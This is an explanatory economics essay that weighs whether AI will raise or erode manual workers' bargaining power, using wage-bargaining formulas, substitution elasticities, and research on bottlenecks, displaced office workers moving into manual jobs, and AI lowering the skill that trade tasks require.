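# Would AI Raise or Erode the Bargaining Power of Manual Workers?

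## What manual work and bargaining power mean

Manual work is paid work that people do mainly by acting on physical things or by being there in person, such as wiring a house, running a press, driving a lorry, cleaning an office or washing a patient. Bargaining power is workers' ability to win better pay and conditions than their employer would otherwise offer, whether they negotiate individually or through a union. Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise or erode manual workers' bargaining power, and economists disagree about which it will do.

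The question arises now because AI has advanced much faster at work done on a computer than at physical work. AI systems write software, draft contracts and answer customers, but no machine on sale can come to a house and replace a leaking pipe. Newman (2026) writes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that virtually all the visible progress has been in knowledge work, which can be done inside a computer, and that jobs such as plumbing a bathroom require longer and more complicated planning than robots can yet manage.

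Some economists expect manual workers to become scarcer relative to everything AI makes cheap, and therefore better paid. Others expect that gain to disappear because displaced office workers will move into manual jobs, AI will guide beginners through work that used to take years to learn, or robots will become able to do the work. Still others think that unions, law and the number of available jobs matter more than the technology.

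### Three kinds of manual work

Manual work can be divided into skilled trades, routine operation and driving, and in-person services. Skilled trades are jobs that need long training, such as electrician, plumber, welder and cooling technician. Routine operators and drivers run machines, pack and move goods, and drive vehicles. In-person services include cleaning, cooking and hands-on care.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 161.3 million people in work in the United States in 2024. Of these, 14.4 million worked in construction, maintenance and natural resources, 19.9 million in production, transport and the moving of materials, and 26.5 million in service occupations, together 60.7 million, or 38% of the total. These groups correspond only loosely to types of manual work. The first includes farm workers and building labourers as well as tradespeople, the second includes welders, and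 the third includes police officers but not nurses.

AI and robots affect the three kinds of work differently. Robots do best where an employer can arrange the workplace around them. The research group Epoch AI found in *Where autonomy works* (2026) that robots already pick goods in warehouses with over 99% reliability, because the setting is stable and the task simple. Building sites change from day to day, and robots there handle at most single steps, such as laying bricks. Driving falls in between. The robotaxi company Waymo operates in 11 cities, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026), but nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere.

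Homes are also hard for robots because every kitchen is different. Even so, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports that a San Francisco firm is betting on humanoid robots for a home-cleaning service.

Training requirements matter as much as robotics to manual workers' bargaining power. A laid-off bookkeeper can start cleaning offices within days but needs years to qualify as an electrician. So crowding-in, the movement of displaced office workers into manual jobs, should reach services and driving before the trades. By contrast, simplification, meaning AI that lowers the skill a task requires, threatens tradespeople most, because the skill their work requires keeps others out.

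### Absolute pay, relative pay and bargaining power

Absolute wages, relative wages and bargaining power are easy to confuse. The absolute wage is what a worker earns, preferably adjusted for prices. The relative wage is one group's pay divided by another's. Bargaining power is the ability to win better terms, and it can change while both wages stay the same, for example when workers use it to get safer sites or predictable shifts.

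Relative and real wages can move in opposite directions, as they did in the year to the third quarter of 2026. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026), median weekly pay in full-time service jobs rose 2.0%, from $795 to $811, while pay for managers and professionals rose 0.5%, from $1,662 to $1,671. Service workers' pay therefore rose from 47.8% to 48.5% of managers' and professionals' pay. But prices rose 3.5%, so service workers could buy about 1.4% less than the year before, and managers and professionals lost even more buying power.

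A single year of such figures is weak evidence. In the same data, the median for male service workers fell by 2.3% and the median for female service workers rose by 1.7%, yet the combined median rose by more than 1.7%, which can happen with medians from a sample survey.

### The wage bargain

Economists often describe pay with a formula from bargaining theory, known as the Nash bargain after the mathematician John Nash:

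wage = (1 − b) × outside option + b × worker's output

Workers earn their outside option plus a fraction b of the gap between that and their output. The outside option is what a worker can fall back on if the two sides fail to agree, and output is what the worker's labour is worth to the employer. The number b, between 0 and 1, is the worker's share of bargaining strength. If b is 0, workers earn only their outside option, and if b is 1, they keep everything they produce.

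Bargaining power in the ordinary sense includes the outside option as well as b, because an electrician with three standing job offers can win better terms than one with none, even if b is the same for both. Economists often use the term for b alone.

*Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) puts b at about 0.1, based on an average of studies of how much of a firm's productivity gains reaches its workers. If an electrician produces $50 an hour and could earn $30 elsewhere, the wage is 0.9 × $30 + 0.1 × $50, or $32 an hour.

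The employer has an outside option too. In the fuller version of the formula, the wage falls by b times what the employer would make without this worker. Jäger and colleagues leave this term out of their main equation, on the standard assumption that firms keep opening jobs until an unfilled post is worth nothing. The term matters with AI because the employer may be able to fall back on a robot or an AI-guided beginner. The table uses invented numbers and changes one term at a time.

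| What changes | Outside option | Output | b | Employer's fallback | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $30 | $50 | 0.1 | $0 | $32.00 |
| Rival contractors raise their offers | $35 | $50 | 0.1 | $0 | $36.50 |
| Newcomers compete for the other jobs | $25 | $50 | 0.1 | $0 | $27.50 |
| An AI tool makes the electrician more productive | $30 | $60 | 0.1 | $0 | $33.00 |
| A union doubles the workers' share | $30 | $50 | 0.2 | $0 | $34.00 |
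| A robot would earn the employer $10 an hour | $30 | $50 | 0.1 | $10 | $31.00 |

AI can change every term, though it affects b mostly through unions and law. With b this low, the wage depends mostly on the outside option. A $5 change in the outside option moves the wage by $4.50, whereas a $10 gain in output adds only $1. The robot has little direct effect on the wage until it would earn the employer more than $20 an hour. Above that point, the employer does better without the electrician and the job disappears. Well before then, robots at other firms may have reduced the offers that make up the outside option.

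All this depends on what the worker's outside option is. Many models assume it is unemployment. Jäger and colleagues tested this with four Austrian reforms between 1976 and 2001 that raised unemployment benefits for some workers but not others. The formula predicted that each extra dollar of benefit would raise wages by 24 to 48 cents, but the measured effect was less than one cent. Blue-collar wages responded little more than other wages.

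One explanation is that employed people fall back on other jobs rather than on benefits. Two studies support it. Schubert, Stansbury and Taska's *Employer Concentration and Outside Options* uses 16 million American résumés to trace which occupations people move between, and finds that better job options outside a worker's own occupation raise pay. It also finds lower wages where a few employers dominate local hiring. Wages in a market at the 95th percentile of employer concentration are 2.6% lower on average than in a typical market, and 7.3% lower for the workers who find it hardest to change occupation. Caldwell and Danieli's *Outside Options in the Labor Market*, which uses German data, attributes a fifth of the pay gap between men and women to differences in their job options.

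A rival explanation is that each side's real threat is to drag out the negotiation, which would make outside options of any kind matter less. The Austrian result is consistent with this, since even the wages of people hired straight out of unemployment responded little to benefits. The formula is best read as a list of the factors that matter, with "outside option" meaning the next-best job. The dollar amounts in the table are illustrations.

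### Tasks, exposure, complements and substitutes

An occupation is made up of tasks. A plumber, for example, writes quotes, orders parts, works out why a boiler has failed, and fits pipe. An occupation's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks that AI could do, or that researchers observe it doing. If AI could do three of a plumber's ten tasks, exposure is 30%. Exposure is highest in well-paid work. UHERO, the economic research organisation of the University of Hawaii, cites a Pew Research Center analysis in which workers in highly exposed jobs earned $33 an hour on average, against $20 in the least exposed. But high exposure does not mean that pay will fall. If AI writes the quotes, the plumber has more time to fit pipe and output rises, whereas if AI tells a novice which valve to replace, the plumber's training becomes less valuable.

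Cheap AI can help or hurt a group of workers, depending on whether AI and those workers are complements or substitutes. Two inputs are complements if more of one raises demand for the other, and substitutes if more of one lowers that demand. In a restaurant kitchen, a second oven complements cooks, because the restaurant can serve more tables and the owner needs another cook. A dishwashing machine substitutes for the person at the sink by doing the same job.

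The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which firms shift the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Inputs are called complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. If the price of AI office work halves relative to manual work and the elasticity is 0.5, firms use about 1.4 times as much AI office work per hour of manual work, and their spending on it falls by 29% relative to manual pay. With an elasticity of 2, they use four times as much, and relative spending on it doubles. Manual workers' share of the combined spending therefore rises in the first case and falls in the second.

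### Three kinds of AI oversight

Governments can act on several of these terms. AI oversight here means three kinds of public rules: limits on building data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, rules on AI at work, and safety rules for the most capable models. A limit on data centres removes construction jobs, and so some of an electrician's outside options. A rule that a lorry must carry a human driver weakens the employer's fallback. Safety rules for the most capable models, such as mandatory testing before release, affect pay only indirectly, if they slow the technology or change its direction. An electrician could reasonably want rules on AI at work and oppose limits on data centres.

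### Machines and pay before 2022

Earlier technology mostly hurt manual workers, at least relative to more educated ones. Lawrence Katz's *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (2025) traces American pay gaps back to 1825. As production moved from artisans' shops to factories powered by water, steam and later electricity, machines took over manual tasks and demand grew for people with more schooling. Clerks' pay rose relative to production workers' pay. Although mechanization continued, the gap narrowed sharply between 1910 and 1960 because high schools turned out educated workers faster than employers' demand for them grew.

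Computers reopened the pay gap between office and manual workers after 1980 by raising demand for college graduates while their numbers grew more slowly than before. The gap is usually measured by the college wage premium, the percentage or logarithmic difference between the pay of graduates and non-graduates. This is a rough stand-in, since many office workers have no degree. According to the estimates summarized in McKay (2025), *What happened to the college wage premium?*, American college graduates earned about 39% more than workers with only a high-school diploma in 1980 and about 79% more in 2000. For men, part of the rise came from a fall in high-school graduates' pay after inflation.

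Then the premium stalled. Katz dates the end of the rise to 2015. In *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) find that most of the rise was over by 2000, and that the premium was 75% in 2023. They argue that a growing supply of graduates cannot be the main reason for the stall, because supply also grew through the 1980s, when the premium was climbing. They put most weight on demand, estimating that technology raised relative demand for graduates about a quarter as fast in 1997–2023 as in 1961–1996. By their estimates, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and non-graduates also rose from about 2.5 to 6, so employers became much readier to hire non-graduates when graduates grew expensive.

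The stall began well before generative AI, and Bengali told McKay that she would not attribute it to AI specifically. The premium has since started to fall. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) reports a drop from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026 on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to a drop from roughly 87% to 78%.

Katz doubts that the older pattern will continue unchanged. Conventional computing automates routine tasks, which a programmer can spell out step by step. AI can learn tasks that nobody has spelled out, and much of graduates' work consists of such tasks.

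## The case that AI makes manual work scarcer and better paid

When AI speeds up mental work, the other work a job requires becomes the bottleneck. A building firm whose AI draws up plans in minutes could design a hundred houses a week, but it can finish only as many as its crews can build. Every other firm with the same software has the same problem, so they all bid for the same bricklayers and electricians, whose pay goes up.

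Economists call a step like bricklaying a weak link because it limits the output of the whole process. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects weak links to delay the large gains from AI until machines can do the vast majority of them. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to American growth and find that automation has helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Within single tasks, capital's productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. The tasks that people still do should therefore become more expensive compared with everything else.

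The weak-links argument alone does not show that the remaining tasks will be manual. In Jones's own example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still does the thinking task of deciding which matrix to invert. The argument implies higher pay for plumbers only if AI will do most thinking well before robots do most physical work. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build that premise into their model by separating intelligence, which grows as fast as computing does, from physical capital and labour, which do not.

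### A two-input economy

Suppose an economy makes one good from physical work P and intelligence work I. Only people do physical work, and their number stays the same. People and AI both do intelligence work. A standard formula for output, with equal weight on each input, is

output = (½P^r + ½I^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity of substitution

If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to 2PI/(P + I). Competition among employers pushes the pay for a unit of physical work to the amount that one more unit would add to output, which is the slope of the formula with respect to P, or 2I²/(P + I)².

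When physical work (P) and intelligence work (I) both equal 1, output is 1, a unit of physical work earns 0.50, and manual workers receive 50% of output. If AI raises I to 4, output rises to 1.60, pay for a unit of physical work rises to 1.28, and the manual share rises to 80%. The price of a unit of intelligence work falls from 0.50 to 0.08, and an office worker who does the same work as the AI has to accept that price or find other work.

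If the elasticity is 2, r is ½ and output is (½√P + ½√I)². Increasing I to 4 now raises output to 2.25, but physical pay reaches only 0.75 and the manual share falls to a third. The next table extends both cases.

| Intelligence work (I) | Manual pay, elasticity 0.5 | Manual share, elasticity 0.5 | Manual pay, elasticity 2 | Manual share, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
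| 4 | 1.28 | 80% | 0.75 | 33% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94% | 1.25 | 20% |
| 100 | 1.96 | 99% | 2.75 | 9% |

The manual share rises when the two kinds of work are complements and falls when they are substitutes. But manual pay rises in both cases, unless the two are perfectly interchangeable, in which case it stays the same.

The last row shows a less familiar result. With an elasticity of 0.5, which makes physical work a tight bottleneck, manual workers gain a lot early, but output can never exceed twice the amount of physical work, and their pay cannot pass 2. With an elasticity of 2, their pay has no ceiling. Once intelligence work has grown about 44-fold, they earn more than they would with an elasticity of 0.5, though office workers and the owners of AI get most of the income. A low elasticity therefore helps manual workers gain relative to everyone else, but it is not necessarily better for what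 they can buy.

These gains depend on P staying at 1, but displaced office workers moving into manual work would raise it, and so would robots. The gains also depend on AI being very capable. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), a guest commentary, concludes that automation could be good news for workers only if it vastly outperforms them. In the example, AI that adds just 10% to intelligence work raises manual pay from 0.50 to 0.55 at an elasticity of 0.5, and to 0.51 at an elasticity of 2.

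Workers might not get all of the gain, for two reasons. First, the example assumes that employers compete for workers. Pay depends mostly on rival offers, so a shortage of electricians raises it less in a town where one or two firms do most of the hiring. Second, physical production needs land, copper, machines and permits as well as labour. If one of those runs short first, its owner collects the premium.

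### How easily thinking can replace hands

Nobody has observed intelligence work growing fourfold while the manual workforce stayed the same size, so economists estimate the elasticity from proxies, usually the elasticity between skilled and unskilled workers. In *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues corrected 729 estimates from 76 studies for statistical biases and arrived at 0.6 to 0.9 for the United States. But the same team later put the average at 4, with a lower bound of 2, in *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution*. The first range would place manual workers in the left half of the table, and the second in the right half or beyond it. Bengali and colleagues' recent American estimate of 6 between graduates and non-graduates would also put them on the right.

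But these numbers measure how readily employers swap graduates and non-graduates for each other. Employers can do this partly because graduates can also do physical work that software cannot, such as driving a van or carrying plasterboard. Using these numbers for AI therefore probably overstates how well it can replace physical work.

Matthew Barnett took a more direct approach in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*. He had an AI model label the tasks in a US government database of occupations and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. He then used the Covid-19 pandemic as an experiment. About a third of American workers moved to remote work within months, yet output fell by only about 9%, and he attributes much of that fall to people who stopped working altogether. He reasons that output would have fallen much further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person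 work. Fitting the two-input formula to the data gave him an elasticity of 12.9, which he tells readers to take with a huge grain of salt. His scenarios use elasticities from 0.5, which he takes from studies of how people trade off food against other goods, to 10, and he thinks the higher values are more likely. At 10, the economy grows more than tenfold and physical work is not much of a bottleneck.

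A reply, *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, objects to that estimate on the grounds that the tasks that moved online in 2020 were the ones best suited to being done online, so the episode is weak evidence about the tasks that didn't move, and that government stimulus was also propping up output. The more interesting objection is that an elasticity measured today may not hold after AI has multiplied intelligence work by a thousand.

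The reply shows this with an economy of two firms, one of accountants and one of bricklayers, that use remote and non-remote work in different proportions. Customers switch easily between the firms' products, with an elasticity of 10, but the two kinds of work substitute poorly for each other inside each firm, with an elasticity of 0.25. The economy-wide elasticity starts at 9.56 because customers buy more accounting when remote work is cheap. As remote work keeps growing, even the accountants are limited by the small amount of non-remote work they need. Both firms spend a growing share of their budgets on it, and the economy-wide elasticity falls below 1. In another version, with an elasticity of 0.01 inside the firms, the economy-wide elasticity starts above 10, but output still stalls at about 2.3 times its original level.

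The reply's numbers illustrate what is possible and are not estimates, but its point is good and favours the bottleneck argument in the long run. When AI is cheap, people can substitute software for kitchen extensions, but every extension they do buy needs a crew. A high elasticity now is therefore weak evidence that manual workers will lose share later.

The bottleneck in physical work could last for most of a century and still be temporary. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) works through an example in which machines need far more computing power for physical work than for cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as grasping a cup, are often hard for machines. In the example, computers take over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical task after about 92. Between those dates, workers as a whole keep about half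 of all income because physical work still requires people. By year 100, their share is zero. The dates follow from assumptions about computing power and are not forecasts.

### Two centuries of patents

*Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) provides the best historical evidence for the argument. It examines which jobs past inventions helped and hurt, then uses the results to project the effect of AI.

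They had a language model summarize what was new in each American patent from the mid-nineteenth century to 2024. Official descriptions of occupations go back only to 1939, so they had another language model search the web and list about fourteen tasks for every census occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010. They converted the summaries and tasks into strings of numbers that represent their meaning, and counted a task as exposed to a patent when the match between the two was in the top 5%. Exposure therefore measures how much of an era's invention was aimed at a job's tasks, which is not quite the same as the share of tasks a machine could do.

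The researchers measure each occupation's average exposure across all tasks and how concentrated that exposure is. Concentration is high when inventions affect only a few tasks. The researchers theorize that concentration protects workers, because they can shift the time they save to tasks that machines have not touched.

From 1910, when the census began to record industries, the results fit the theory. Among occupations with equally concentrated exposure, those with average exposure one standard deviation higher grew about 8 percentage points less over the following decade. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration added about 4.5 points. Industries in which patenting accelerated also gained jobs in all occupations, by 8 to 10 points per standard deviation. Inventors might have been targeting jobs that were already changing, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the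 inventions that earlier breakthroughs in other fields would have predicted. The estimates for exposure and concentration barely changed.

For most of this history, technology hurt manual workers. Liu and colleagues describe a window-glass machine that replaced glassblowers. The wages of blowers and their assistants fell by 40%, and several skilled trades disappeared. Exposure of manual tasks to new technology was associated with falling employment throughout the period after 1910. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with rising employment up to about 1970, because calculating machines and similar tools made office workers more useful, and with falling employment from the 1960s on, as software began to do the work itself. Exposure of tasks that consist of dealing with people showed no effect on employment. Between 1910 and 2020, technology raised demand for the most educated fifth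 of occupations by about 1.1 percentage points a year relative to the least educated fifth.

For AI, the researchers reversed the assumption about which tasks machines take over. In their main scenario, AI can do every cognitive task that takes less than a year to learn, is half as effective at those that take one to five years, and can do no other tasks. The scenario also assumes that the price of AI falls by 14% a year, as the price of computer hardware did between 1984 and 2015. Under these assumptions, demand for the most educated occupations falls by 0.65% a year relative to the least educated, or about 6% over a decade. Compared with jobs in production, transport and construction, demand falls by 0.85% a year for clerical and technical workers, 0.59% for managers, and 0.29% for sales staff and professionals. Occupations that need a moderate amount of education lose the most. Kellogg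 Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026), an article about the research published by the university where three of the four researchers work, gives the horizon as the next 5 to 10 years.

The old trend therefore reverses, at a bit over half its former speed. When the researchers substituted a different, widely used measure of what AI can do, the gap between high- and low-education jobs nearly doubled, to 1.21% a year. The price assumption also looks cautious. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, cites evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or faster. Together, those rates would cut the cost of a given AI task by about 65% a year. However, past inventions took about fifty years to have their full effect,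 because firms adopt slowly.

The researchers assumed that AI does only cognitive work, so the direction of their result is less informative than its size. In a comment published with the paper, William Kerr objected that firms are investing heavily in combining AI with robots, and that once robots enter the picture "all bets are off".

The projection's method compares occupations with one another, so it cannot detect anything that raises or lowers demand for all of them at once. Kellogg Insight notes that the number of blue-collar jobs need not grow, since the projection means only that they will make up a larger share of the jobs that remain. If demand for office workers fell by 15% and demand for manual workers by 10%, the projection would be correct and manual workers would be relatively scarcer, but an electrician would still have fewer job offers to bargain with.

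### AI that directs human hands

AI might also raise the output of manual workers before robots can replace them. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical industry to pass through a stage they call AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, or perhaps just carry a phone, so that AI could watch them work and give each of them specific advice in real time. AI would also find better ways to run the factory and coordinate large projects, adjusting the plan as people work. Davidson and Hadshar place this stage before fully autonomous factories because it doesn't need better robots. Many people would do physical work in this stage, because their thinking would no longer be needed.

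They estimate a gain of about tenfold. Better-instructed workers would produce about twice as much, better-run firms about three times as much, and the arrival of former office workers would double the manual workforce. They call the note rough, and the first two factors are generous. The figure for workers comes from studies of how far the best employees outperform the average in the same firm, and it assumes that advice can close the whole gap. Some of that gap must come from strength, dexterity and practice, which advice can't provide. The figure for firms has a similar weakness, since the best firms also own better equipment.

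Higher output per worker does not always raise pay. In the two-input economy with an elasticity of 0.5, suppose AI direction lets each manual worker do two units of physical work instead of one. If intelligence work has already grown to 4, each worker's pay rises from 1.28 to 1.78. If intelligence work is still at 1, pay falls from 0.50 to 0.44, because the extra physical work cuts the price of each unit by more than half. Manual workers therefore gain from their own productivity only when intelligence work is already plentiful. That assumption suits this stage, since the AI that directs the workers also supplies the intelligence work.

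In a footnote, Davidson and Hadshar write that pay for physical work might rise, but that this becomes less clear if many more people take it up. They add that wages might become more equal, since people who follow the same instructions are easier to exchange for one another. That would be good for a labourer who earns much less than a welder today and bad for the welder. They also note that workers could lose freedom in return for the extra output. Higher pay might then come with worse conditions, such as having every movement filmed.

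### Quotes, paperwork and fault-finding

Tradespeople can benefit from AI without waiting for headsets. Suppose a self-employed plumber works eight hours a day and spends two of them on quotes, invoices and ordering parts. If AI does all of that, the plumber has eight hours for plumbing instead of six, a third more. The first plumber to do this keeps nearly the whole gain, because one person's extra hours hardly affect the going rate.

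When every plumber does it, the supply of plumbing rises by a third and the price has to fall. With an elasticity of demand of 1.34, the value that Liu and colleagues assume between occupations, the price falls by about 19% and each plumber's takings still rise by about 8%. With an elasticity of 0.5, takings fall by a quarter. Lower prices won't make people want a third more boiler repairs, but they may lead more people to refit a bathroom. Where a shortage has kept customers waiting for months, the extra hours meet that unserved demand, and plumbers should earn more.

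AI's effect on pay also depends on which tasks it removes. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over the simpler part of the accounting clerks' work and left the part that needs expertise, so employers hired fewer of them and paid them more. Inventory clerks lost the more expert part of their job, and their pay fell as the work opened up to more people. By this logic, plumbers should benefit from handing their invoices to AI, because invoicing takes time but is not what makes them hard to replace.

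The patent study supports the same conclusion. It found that concentrated exposure protects jobs, which suggests that workers shift their time to the tasks machines don't do. But Christina Patterson, who also commented on Liu and colleagues, suggested that jobs may instead survive because machines don't do the core task. The language model had split a telephone operator's single core task, connecting calls, into many small ones, so a machine that eliminated the job could appear to affect many tasks. Both explanations imply that plumbers' jobs are protected if their core task is fitting pipe and AI does the quotes.

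Fault-finding is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues mention an older patent that matches an aircraft mechanic's task of diagnosing mechanical and hydraulic failures, and they suggest that such technology may well have helped mechanics rather than replaced them. An AI model that reads an error code and suggests the three most likely causes could similarly help a heating engineer get to the next job an hour sooner. But diagnosis is also a large part of what an apprentice spends years learning. If the software is good enough to guide a beginner, the result is simplification, and the same thing happens to heating engineers as happened to the inventory clerks.

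## The case that new entrants will hold manual pay down

Heating engineers could face competition from office workers who lose their jobs to AI, as well as from AI-guided beginners. These office workers will need other work, and much of what is still open to them will be physical. Economists who expect this influx accept most of the bottleneck argument, but they reject its assumption that the number of manual workers stays the same while intelligence work grows.

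The two-input economy shows how much depends on that assumption. Manual pay there depends only on the ratio of intelligence work (I) to physical work (P). Suppose AI raises total intelligence work from 1 to 1.5 while displaced office workers double physical work to 2. Each unit of physical work then has 0.75 units of intelligence work instead of 1, and at an elasticity of 0.5 its pay falls from 0.50 to 0.37. If AI instead raises intelligence work to 4, pay rises to 0.89 even with the newcomers, compared with 1.28 without them.

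| What happens | Physical work (P) | Intelligence work (I) | Manual pay, elasticity 0.5 | Manual pay, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One in ten other workers moves, AI adds nothing | 1.17 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| One in ten other workers moves, AI adds half | 1.17 | 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Manual workforce doubles, AI adds half | 2 | 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
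| Manual workforce doubles, AI quadruples intelligence work | 2 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

About 61 million Americans work in the three broad groups that contain most manual jobs, and about 101 million work elsewhere, so doubling the manual workforce would require about 60% of the others to move into it. If one in ten moved, the manual workforce would grow by about 17%, and AI would need to increase intelligence work by only 17% to cancel the effect on manual pay. The greatest risk to manual workers therefore comes from AI that can replace office workers but can't produce much more than they did.

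### A wage that rises and then falls

Kording and Marinescu model this more fully. Their economy has a physical sector, which uses machines, buildings and people, and an intelligence sector, which uses AI and people. The physical sector includes any work that someone must do in person, so it covers surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court as well as manual work. Workers move between the sectors until both pay the same.

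As AI takes over more intelligence tasks, it affects wages in two ways. The scale effect raises them because the intelligence sector produces more, which makes each physical worker more valuable. The reallocation effect lowers them because people who lose intelligence tasks move to the physical sector, where more workers share the same machines and buildings. In an interview with Penn Today, Marinescu compared this second effect to having more and more drivers for the same number of cars.

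In the baseline version, the manual wage rises if automation increases total output by a larger percentage than it increases the share of workers in physical jobs, and falls if the share grows by more. The elasticity of substitution between the sectors is 0.6, which magnifies the difference between the two percentages. If output grows by 5% while the physical share of employment grows from 30% to 33%, a 10% increase, the wage falls by about 7.5%.

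The scale effect is stronger at first and the reallocation effect is stronger later, so the wage rises and then falls. Business Insider's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says* reports Marinescu's warning that wage growth may slow once AI has taken over about a third of cognitive tasks. Solving the model with its published baseline values puts the peak at the point where AI does about 30% of intelligence tasks, with the wage about a third above its level before any automation. The wage stays within 1% of the peak while AI does between 20% and 40% of these tasks, and is about a fifth below the peak once AI does all of them.

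This path is an illustration rather than a forecast. Kording and Marinescu say they chose two of the baseline values, the weight of physical output in the economy and the weight of machines within the physical sector, to illustrate a hump. When they raise the weight of physical output from 0.20 to 0.35, wages rise until full automation. Lowering the elasticity of substitution between the physical and intelligence sectors to 0.5 also leaves wages higher at full automation than at the start, whereas raising it to 0.9 leaves them much lower. Their baseline elasticity of 0.6 comes from research on how manufacturers substitute machines for labour, because nobody has measured it directly for physical and intelligence work.

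The baseline also fits the present economy poorly. Kording and Marinescu estimate that computers had automated about 14% of intelligence tasks by 2018, on the rough assumption that computers caused the whole decline in routine office jobs since the 1980s. At 14%, their model puts 47% of workers in physical jobs, but their own count, based on how many workers need to use their feet or legs, is 30%. Wages in the model peak when about 60% of workers are in physical jobs, so in an economy like today's, more than two-fifths of intelligence workers would have to move into physical jobs before wages began to fall.

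The amount of AI matters as much as the number of tasks it takes over. The hump appears when the stock of AI is fixed and AI spreads to more tasks. Kording and Marinescu also simulate an economy in which AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years while its stock keeps growing. If the stock doubles every six months, it grows about a thousandfold over the five years. Wages then rise quickly and level off only because the amount of physical work is fixed. With the baseline values, the ceiling is about seven times the wage before automation. If the stock doubles every 24 months, it grows less than sixfold, and wages rise more slowly but still do not fall. In the simulation, wages fall only when AI grows slowly and the sectors substitute for each other, at an elasticity of 1.33, and they recover after full automation.

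Labour moves freely in this model and every worker is the same, so there is only one wage. Everyone's pay therefore follows the hump, and the model cannot show whether plumbers gain on accountants. Free movement rules out a manual premium, because any premium would attract accountants until it vanished. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that in practice people lose pay when they change occupation. That loss hurts laid-off accountants but protects plumbers, who would benefit from the scale effect for years before the reallocation effect reached them.

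In the model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in physical jobs rises. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording calls that share "your canary". By this test, automation was not yet threatening wages when the paper appeared in November 2025. Estimates by Hampole and colleagues, which Kording and Marinescu cite, imply that AI adoption slightly reduced the share of workers in jobs such as preparing and serving food, because firms without AI grew less. But the test gives no early warning for a particular trade. Many newcomers could become electricians without raising the share of workers in physical jobs, if other physical jobs were shrinking.

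Kording and Marinescu recommend spending more on physical capital, because a cook who moves into a new restaurant doesn't crowd the cooks in an old one. When they double the stock of machines and buildings in their model, the wage rises faster and peaks higher. They suggest subsidies for construction and hospitality, which would also give building workers more employers to choose from.

### Taxing AI when manual work becomes attractive

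Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, ask what a government should do as manual work comes to pay better than cognitive work. In their model, some people are good at cognitive work and others at manual work. The government wants to share income between the two groups, but if it taxes the better-paid group too heavily, its members will work less and pass for members of the other group.

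As long as cognitive workers are the group whose incentives limit redistribution, the best policy is to subsidise AI, because it narrows the pay gap, and to tax ordinary machines, because they widen it. Once AI has raised manual pay far enough relative to cognitive pay, manual workers become that group, and the government should instead tax AI and subsidise both ordinary machines and manual work. A universal basic income would not change these recommendations.

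Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. But their model fixes each person's type for life, so nobody in it can switch. It also assumes that AI raises manual pay relative to cognitive pay. The paper therefore shows how to tax a manual premium if one appears, but it is not evidence that one will appear or last. Its subsidy for manual work would shrink the premium, because people would do more manual work and the pre-tax wage for it would fall.

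### How AI could lower the skill a job needs

Simplification could bring newcomers into manual work even if no office jobs disappeared. The most detailed model of simplification, in Althoff and Reichardt's *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (2026), produces better results for manual workers than the general argument implies.

In the model, AI can make everyone faster at a task, take the task over, or simplify it. Skills are rated from 1 to 7, and workers who fall short of a requirement are less productive, with a penalty that grows with the square of the gap. Workers one step short in one skill produce 4.3% less at the task than people who meet the requirement, those two steps short about 16% less, and those three steps short about 33% less.

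Simplifying a task therefore helps the least qualified workers most. Suppose AI lowers a task's requirement by one step, the most common change in the moderate scenario. A beginner who was three steps short is now two steps short and produces about 25% more. Someone who was one step short produces about 4.5% more. A fully qualified electrician produces the same as before, so the electrician's advantage over the beginner shrinks.

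Althoff and Reichardt estimated the value of skills from the careers of Americans whom a government survey has followed since 1979. Nobody has measured the skill requirements of individual tasks, so they had language models rate 19,530 tasks on 35 skills, and then rate how far AI would simplify, speed up or take over each task. The ratings closely match official data on whole occupations. They ran their economic model for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress.

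The 90-10 wage ratio, which is the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th, falls by 24% in the moderate scenario, 13% with slow progress and 33% with rapid progress. Simplification causes this narrowing of the wage gap, and without it inequality would rise slightly. Average wages rise by 28% in the moderate scenario.

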